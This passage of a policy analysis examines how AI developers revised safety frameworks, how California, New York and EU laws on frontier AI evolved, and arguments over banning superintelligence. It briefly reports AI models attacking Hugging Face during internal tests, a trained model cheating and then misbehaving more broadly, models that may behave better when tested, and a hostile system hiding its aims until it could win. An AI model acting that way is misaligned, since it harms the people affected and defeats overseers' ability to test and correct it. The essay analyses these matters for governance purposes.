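*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also says that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the situation had really changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI reasoned that once a dangerous system is available elsewhere,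 strict safeguards on its own models protect people less, because those who want to cause harm can use the other system instead.

Anthropic's change was larger, because it had promised more. Its first policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with two lists for each threshold. The first sets out what Anthropic itself plans to do. The second gives its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

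The gap between the lists can be wide. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, the industry recommendation is that even a well-funded team shouldn't be able to steal them or reliably jailbreak them. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and tell policymakers how to detect them.

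Anthropic described the reason as a collective action problem. If a careful company stopped and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, one careful team does almost no good, which gives Anthropic's argument some support.

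But the promise was supposed to matter in those conditions. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and that Congress might not act. A promise to pause gives the public little protection if it lasts only until pausing would hurt the company's business. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz regretted the loss of hard commitments but thought it more honest to drop them openly than to break them quietly later. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, feared that other companies would treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

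Anthropic kept some firm promises, which depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
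- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the case that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless.

### When everyone waits for everyone else

Suppose five companies each have a model that carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe with weak safeguards and 0.2 percent with strong ones, and that the risks are independent. If all five use weak safeguards, the total risk is 9.6 percent. If only one company switches to strong safeguards, the total falls to 7.9 percent, and if all five switch, it falls to 1 percent. So Anthropic is right that a company can't do much alone. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the total risk is almost ten times what it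 would be with strong safeguards.

Now suppose all five promise to use strong safeguards as long as the others do. They all keep the promise if everyone is careful, but they also keep it if everyone is careless, because then nobody has met the condition. The promise therefore gives no company a reason to go first. And if one of the five never made the promise, it could release the other four from theirs by not using strong safeguards.

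OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the careless developer helps only a little. Suppose safeguards are scored out of ten, and OpenAI scores 8. If a rival that scores 2 releases a dangerous model, this rule alone would let OpenAI drop to 3. The condition about overall risk might prevent that, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met, and its own contribution to the risk will often look small next to everyone else's. If every company copied the clause, the least careful one would largely determine how careful the rest had to be.

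Conditional promises sometimes work. Two countries may each agree to destroy missiles if the other does, because inspectors can count them. AI companies have no equivalent inspections, and they keep much of the relevant evidence secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply, and hopes companies will demonstrate their safety measures in ways that others can verify. Google likewise states in its framework that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly, according to *ConductAtlas*, a site that tracks company policies. This is true of security and is a good argument for a law or a treaty, but without one it gives every company the same reason to wait.

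### Anthropic reaches a threshold

The revised policy faced a serious test in November 2026. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires AI to make two years of normal progress in one, and automation to be a plausible cause of much of the speedup. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency normally each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year.

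Anthropic had found this threshold hard to define, and kept changing the definition as its models approached it. In July it specified that the threshold would not apply if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress gives less reason to expect. The explanation is reasonable, but outsiders will find it harder to trust a rule when the company that has to obey it changes it often.

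METR checked Anthropic's reasoning twice. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

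Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not say that any current model had met the threshold. Acting on a forecast is sensible, because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. But Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts, so outsiders can't fully judge the decision. METR could see much more than the public, though Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. Amodei had proposed this arrangement, and a White House accord also encouraged it.

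Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if it crossed such a threshold without the required safeguards. Under the new one, it plans to keep detailed records of its AI development and have AI systems search them for sabotage by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and more alignment tests. It recommends much stronger measures for the industry, with protection against the most capable governments and controls that would prevent even a company's chief executive from using its models to cause a catastrophe.

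Although Anthropic had given up its promise to pause, on November 30 it went beyond its plan and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks best and, unless one of the promises about competitors applies, resume whenever it thinks best.

### Grades from outside

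The best-known outside assessment is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, test results and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to June 3. Each reviewer gave a grade in every area, and the institute averaged them. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades overall and in the two areas closest to the frameworks:

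| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Existential safety, which covers preparations for controlling much more powerful AI, was the weakest area. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that it had also received only Ds and Fs in December 2025. Reviewers credited efforts such as Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's call for global institutions, but considered them "entirely inadequate". They doubted methods that look inside a model or read its reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

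The grades have several weaknesses. They depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that took precautions in private could score badly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and all four were among the five lowest scorers. Reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, which was 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

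The institute isn't neutral either. It organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and the panel included Stuart Russell, who had helped with the letter, and David Krueger, who initiated the one-sentence statement on extinction. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could object that the reviewers who graded existential safety assumed the danger was real without showing it. They marked Mistral down partly because its leaders dismiss the danger, which is a failure of preparation only if the danger is real.

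That objection doesn't apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because their leaders signed the statement. The three companies got D grades for how they prepare for a catastrophe that they consider possible.

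## 2024 to 2026: which laws the companies supported and opposed

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, but it has to obey a law even when the law is inconvenient. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made such frameworks compulsory. The year before, Altman had asked the US Senate for licensing and Amodei had asked for compulsory tests, so the bill showed whether their companies would accept binding rules when a legislature proposed them.

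### SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train, which excluded almost every start-up. According to AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass deaths from biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, and comparable harm caused by a model acting with little human supervision. The bill therefore addressed both misuse and loss of control.

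Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, guard against theft and be able to shut the model down promptly. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running. The developer could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and from 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

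If a criminal had used a model to attack a power grid and done $600 million of damage, SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care. The court could have compared the developer's safety plan with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A bad plan would have been harder to defend if another company had a good one, which would have given Amodei's race to the top some legal force. Besides damages, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

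In a letter that July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill unless legislators changed it. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue over an inadequate plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It said it had found many ambiguities in its own policy when it first applied it to a product launch, and that a new state agency with no experience of building models might do worse.

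Anthropic wanted companies to publish a plan but decide its contents themselves. The state would be able to punish them for having no plan, not following it or lying about it, and to step in if a catastrophe was imminent. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic pointed out that no court would blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's plans, because the manufacturer can't prevent them, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

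This is a sensible way to deter accidents that a company can survive and pay for, but a poor way to deter extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Anthropic's exception for imminent danger partly addressed this problem, but the company also wanted to drop the proposed agency best placed to notice such a danger.

Legislators made many of the changes. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added "we are not certain of this" and did not ask him to sign the bill.

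OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill the same day. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter didn't criticise any of the bill's provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI also listed three federal bills it supported. By its description, they would have backed the government's AI Safety Institute, given researchers access to computing resources and paid for AI education, none of which would have restricted OpenAI.

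Google said the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports. Meta, which was giving away its Llama models, feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they might be responsible for everything users did with them. It also complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don’t exist" in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

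Musk supported the bill, though he described the decision as a "tough call" (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). He had just opened a large computing cluster for xAI, which the bill would probably have covered. His support is therefore better evidence of sincerity than his signature on the pause letter.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but said the bill regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them (Newsom, 2024). He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to large models even for basic tasks.

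The first point is a reason to add small models to the law, but a weak reason to leave the largest ones unregulated. Newsom did not hold to it either. Exactly a year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations and applies most of its duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. This suggests that he objected more to what the earlier bill demanded than to which models it covered. That view is defensible, since a badly drawn threshold does less harm if crossing it means publishing a report than if it means facing a lawsuit.

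Wiener said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Fortune (2024) reported.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener also wrote SB 53, which followed the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened. The table compares SB 53 with SB 1047 and with Anthropic's requests.

| | Anthropic's requests, July 2024 | Final SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
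| **Safety plan** | Compulsory; the company decides what is in it | Compulsory; had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Compulsory; the company decides what is in it |
| **Dangerous models** | The state steps in only if catastrophe is imminent | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| **Shutdown** | Not mentioned | Developers must be able to shut models down | Not required |
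| **Outside audits** | Not mentioned | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| **Liability for a catastrophe** | Shared, if a poor plan contributed | The plan's quality helps decide whether the developer took reasonable care | No new liability |
| **Reporting incidents** | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protect employees only | Protect employees and contractors | Protect employees who work on safety risks |

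SB 53 became weaker as it went through the legislature. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described amendments that would have required outside audits from 2030. By September, legislators had removed the audit requirement to satisfy opponents and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee's later analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). For the smallest company subject to the full law, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

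They also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. In July, loss of control counted if it damaged someone's property or finances, but by September it counted only if it killed or injured someone. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so that rule would not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Another rule covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

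SB 53 makes a company follow its safety framework, but also lets the company weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking the law. The law still has some value because it forbids a company from making false statements about its precautions, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Before SB 53, a company could mislead the public about its precautions with little to fear.

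Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, saying the law would prevent companies from cutting back their safety disclosures to compete. The law required little change from Anthropic, which said it would formalise what the company already did. Anthropic also asked for less than it had a year earlier. In its August 2024 letter, it had warned that under transparency rules alone companies could declare very weak precautions and face nothing worse than public disapproval, so it wanted "harder incentives" such as liability. SB 53 has small fines but no liability of this kind. In 2025, Anthropic asked for the law to require more detail about tests and let regulators update the rules, but did not ask for liability.

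Accounts differ on how hard the other companies fought the bill. Government Technology calls Meta and OpenAI two of the bill's largest and most vocal opponents, while Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* says most executives stayed neutral. The committee's September summary named no developer among the opponents, but it listed several trade groups that opposed the bill or wanted changes.

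In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had already done both. The proposal would have let a company satisfy state law through a voluntary agreement like the one OpenAI had with the federal agency.

After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased that California was moving towards harmony with the federal government, according to Tech Policy Press.

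### New York and Europe

New York similarly narrowed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a proposal copied almost word for word from SB 53. City & State New York (2025) reports that legislators agreed to rewrite the act on that basis, with a few changes to strengthen it. For example, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Hochul signed the act in December, and OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law takes effect in January 2027.

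The European Union's AI Act is stricter than either state law. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue and can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be at least $15 million, compared with $1 million in California.

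The code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the act. Its safety chapter covers loss of control as well as weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. The signatures show that OpenAI and Google could accept duties at least as demanding as many of those they had opposed in California a year earlier, and keep releasing models. Signing doesn't prove that a company likes the rules, since the act binds it anyway.

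### Overriding the states

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration to override state laws on frontier AI. That spring, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the act.

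A single national law would avoid the wasted effort of fifty sets of rules, and the federal government, unlike a state, can inspect a developer's work on military systems and negotiate with China. But overriding the states before Congress passes a law leaves companies with no frontier safety law to follow. Anthropic has also said it would prefer federal rules, but it supported the state laws because it did not expect Congress to act in time.

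### Amodei asks for a power to block releases

By June 2026, Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it had been the right approach while the dangers were still vague, because detailed rules might have missed the worst ones. He had seen this with Anthropic's own framework, which left out some of the biggest risks while requirements that mattered little could take up most of the effort. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model proved good enough at finding security flaws to threaten banks and infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and thought serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after.

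Amodei wanted the United States to treat frontier models as it treats aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve before they can carry passengers. An independent tester, either a government agency or a government-authorised private organisation, would check each model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the release or reverse it. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism, to prevent officials from using it against companies they disliked.

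The comparison with aircraft has two weaknesses. Unlike an aircraft, a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. A model can also do damage before anyone releases it, whereas an aircraft in its hangar is harmless. A month after the essay came out, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, when there was no release for a government to block. Amodei's proposal also includes security standards and quick reporting, which would help more in such a case. He added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need stricter rules.

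The essay presents the move beyond transparency as a response to new evidence, but Amodei made much the same request in 2023, when he urged senators to ban the release of any model that failed its safety tests. A year later, Anthropic asked California to drop most enforcement that would apply before harm occurred. This may be partly because he trusted federal testers more than a new state agency. Still, he has now twice asked for government power to block releases when no legislature was about to grant it, and Anthropic resisted a version of that power when California was about to.

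### Campaign money

Both sides also spent money on elections. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates). The network began in 2025 with more than $100 million and favours light national rules over state ones. According to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it planned to campaign against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI was expressing support for a law while its president helped fund a campaign against a sponsor of that law. Brockman donated his own money, not the company's, but a legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next AI bill might still worry about being targeted.

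Meta set up its own super PACs. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

### Why the companies objected

Companies had reasons beyond self-interest to doubt SB 1047's design. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who had no AI models to sell, still saw "substantial problems" with the bill after the August amendments. Anthropic made specific objections and became more favourable to the bill as legislators addressed them. Meta faced a real difficulty because a company that gives away its model can't monitor what people do with it, though Meta also had a commercial interest in protecting that way of releasing models.

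OpenAI's preference for federal rules does not fully explain its opposition to SB 1047. The bill would not have applied where federal law overrode it, so signing it would not have stopped Congress from setting a national standard. A company whose only complaint was that the rules came from a state could have supported the bill until Congress replaced it. OpenAI instead backed federal bills that would not have restricted it, and then proposed that voluntary agreements should count as obeying the law.

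The companies also said that regulation would hurt start-ups and help China. But SB 1047 exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train, and Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, thought the burden was probably manageable. Frazier (2026) notes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions protect them, and that high compliance costs can favour large companies. Anthropic could therefore benefit from regulation, which is a reason to be wary of its support and of the accusation that only opponents of regulation are self-interested.

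OpenAI became friendlier to the bills in both California and New York after legislators removed the parts that could stop a release. Either self-interest or honest doubts about the rules could explain that pattern. A better test is whether a company that rejects one binding rule proposes another that would bind it. Anthropic did so in 2024, with its proposal on liability, and again in 2026. OpenAI offered California no such alternative in its letters, so reluctance to accept binding limits explains its conduct better than a preference for federal ones does. Google and Meta's opposition fits the same explanation, although, unlike OpenAI, neither had asked Congress for a licensing agency the year before.

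## September 2025 to early 2026: calls to stop, and the companies' reasons for going on

None of the laws that the companies argued over in California, New York and Europe would have banned building superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, want governments to ban it everywhere. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare). According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, MIRI thought the public had tired of carefully hedged messages and might act on a blunt one.

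### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop

Developers don't write an AI system's goals. They arrange billions of numbers into repetitive mathematical operations, then train the model by adjusting the numbers until it performs better. Yudkowsky and Soares call the result "grown, not crafted". Training rewards useful behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, as with the agent that learned to reach a particular spot instead of a coin.

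They compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who enjoyed sweet food, because it gave them energy. Their descendants learned chemistry and made sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Similarly, a superintelligence might pursue some by-product of its training in a form its developers never imagined, and have no use for people.

The comparison with evolution shows that pursuing a goal can stop bringing the results it used to as ability grows. It is weaker evidence that nothing the developers wanted would survive. Natural selection also favoured loving one's children, and most people still do. And developers can inspect and retrain a model, whereas nobody supervised evolution.

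Even a good training method would have to work the first time. Developers can safely test a system only while it is too weak to overpower them, but they need the results to hold once it is strong enough to do so. Even a hostile system has a reason to behave well until it could win. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair in flight. Engineers can build another probe if one fails, but nobody could try again if a superintelligence killed everyone.

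If each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, developers can learn more about the new model from tests of the old one, though the new model's incentives might still change sharply at the point where it could win. Amodei rejects the book's conclusion but accepts part of this argument. He thinks hidden faults in training are particularly likely to appear when systems become more powerful than humans.

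Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. It argues that this definition builds the conclusion into the premise, since a system could understand the world without trying to change it. That is a fair point about intelligence in general, but it is less reassuring about the systems now being built, because the companies train AI agents to do both.

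If even the most careful builder would kill everyone, it doesn't help for only one company or country to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban. That November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposed a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until people know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

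### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a 30-word statement. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers can build it "safely and controllably" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

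Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the Pope's adviser on AI; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Signatures rose from about 1,300 to almost 65,000 within weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* and early press reports.

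The heads of the leading American companies, including Altman, Amodei, Musk and Suleyman, did not sign the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, according to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI among the signatories, but none of those companies' leaders.

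Zhang Peng of Z.ai, a Chinese company, was the only chief executive from the eight companies on that list who signed. Signing was probably easy for him, because he had said a month earlier that the idea of superintelligence was too vague to attach to a particular date, as Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025) reports. Z.ai received an F for existential safety the following summer.

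Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had written to the heads of all the major American developers but didn't expect them to sign. He told CBS News, in *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*, that they felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going". But competition is a poor excuse for not signing, because a company can support a ban on everyone and keep racing until the ban arrives. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* calls the company heads' certainty that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief". A better reason not to sign would have been that the statement doesn't explain what to do about a country that refuses to join.

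It is also unclear how much the ban would cover. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* that any reasonable version would have little effect on most AI development. But a company training its next general-purpose model could say that it was building AGI and not superintelligence. The ban might also last a very long time, since lifting it would require a consensus among most researchers, from those who agree with LeCun to those who agree with Yudkowsky.

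The institute released a poll with the statement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 percent wanted proof first that people could control it. Only 5 percent favoured unregulated development. From this last figure, Tegmark claimed that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll doesn't show that, because someone can want both a race and some regulation.

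### Amodei's answer

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on January 26, 2026. In the essay, he asks readers to imagine that his "country of geniuses" appears in about 2027, with 50 million members who think ten times as fast as everyone else. He then lists what a national security adviser should worry about. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) found Amodei's remedies more valuable than his warnings.

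| Risk | What could happen | Some of Amodei's remedies |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | AI systems follow hostile or strange goals of their own and overpower people. | Train models to have a good character, study their inner workings, publish problems, pass transparency laws |
| **Misuse for destruction** | Someone without training makes a biological weapon. | Block dangerous answers, screen orders for synthetic genes, prepare vaccines |
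| **Misuse for seizing power** | A government or company uses AI to dominate its own people or the world. | Deny chips to China, arm democracies with AI, ban mass surveillance and propaganda |
| **Economic disruption** | AI takes people's jobs and concentrates wealth. | Collect better data, reassign staff, give more to charity, raise taxes on the rich |
| **Indirect effects** | Science changes life faster than people can adapt, or people lose their sense of purpose. | Use trustworthy AI to anticipate the problems |

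Amodei is prepared to pay for some safeguards. The classifiers that block questions about biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some Claude models, and he fears that other companies will remove theirs to save money. But he doesn't discuss open-weight models. Blocking and monitoring work only while a company controls the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can avoid both.

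He rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He thinks its proponents mistake a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often such neat stories turn out wrong. Models learn a range of humanlike personalities from their training text, and he thinks the pessimists are wrong to assume that an AI will have a single goal.

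Amodei himself worries that a model might reach a strange conclusion, such as that humans deserve to die because they eat animals, or that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate the other players. He gives a milder, real example in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After it cheated, Claude seemed to decide that it was a bad person and began to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the company find flaws in the tasks. That success supports Amodei's case for trial and error, but researchers had to see the bad behaviour before they could fix it.

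He considered it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially. If one company stopped, others would soon build the same thing, an argument the founders had used a decade earlier. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade or force them to stop. He thought that at most a "slight moderation" was possible, in which the democracies could withhold chips from authoritarian states, gain a lead of a few years, and use some of it to build more carefully.

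### Would China keep going?

Amodei and Hassabis had talked about this at the World Economic Forum in Davos the week before. Hassabis said the world would benefit from a somewhat slower pace, and he told an interviewer that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei also wanted more time, but said America's adversaries were building the same technology and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to those adversaries, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work something out.

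Two of the leading builders would have preferred to go slower, but said rival states made that impossible. Amodei says China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips. Chinese developers, however, produce some of the most powerful open-weight models, and the best of these trail the leading closed models by months.

Part of the explanation is that following is easier than leading. Developers can learn from published research and train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In July 2026 Amodei asked for tighter controls on both chips and distillation, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). This dependence on the leaders weakens his argument about stopping. If American companies released no new models, their rivals would have no better answers to copy. Chinese developers could continue, but probably more slowly than now.

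Chip controls could lengthen the American lead, which matters because a company that is six months ahead can't spend two years on safety without losing its lead. But the controls work only if governments keep them in place, and the Trump administration had just decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips. They also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. And they don't make anyone use the extra time for safety, so an American company could use it to try to beat another American company.

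There is some evidence that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping calling in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control". In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a commentator for the Communist Party's newspaper that it was "better to slow down a bit" for safety's sake. China Daily republished the interview as *Superintelligence development* (2026). Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that Chinese and Western scientists have also jointly warned of loss of control.

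MIRI wants a halt and chose encouraging remarks, none of which is an official offer to stop. China might also call for restraint because it is behind and would gain if the leader slowed down. But Amodei presents no evidence that China would refuse to stop. He infers it from the enormous value of the technology and the lack of enforcement. When he wrote, the United States had never proposed a halt for China to accept or reject, and White House officials were dismissing the danger. The contacts between Washington and Beijing in late 2026 were still months away. His claim that authoritarian states "would simply keep going" was therefore a plausible but untested assumption.

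Amodei also holds the two predictions to different standards. He warns against neat theories when others predict an AI system's behaviour from its incentives, but he relies on a neat theory about incentives to predict what governments will do. Nobody has seen how a superintelligence behaves, or how governments behave when they believe one might kill them all.

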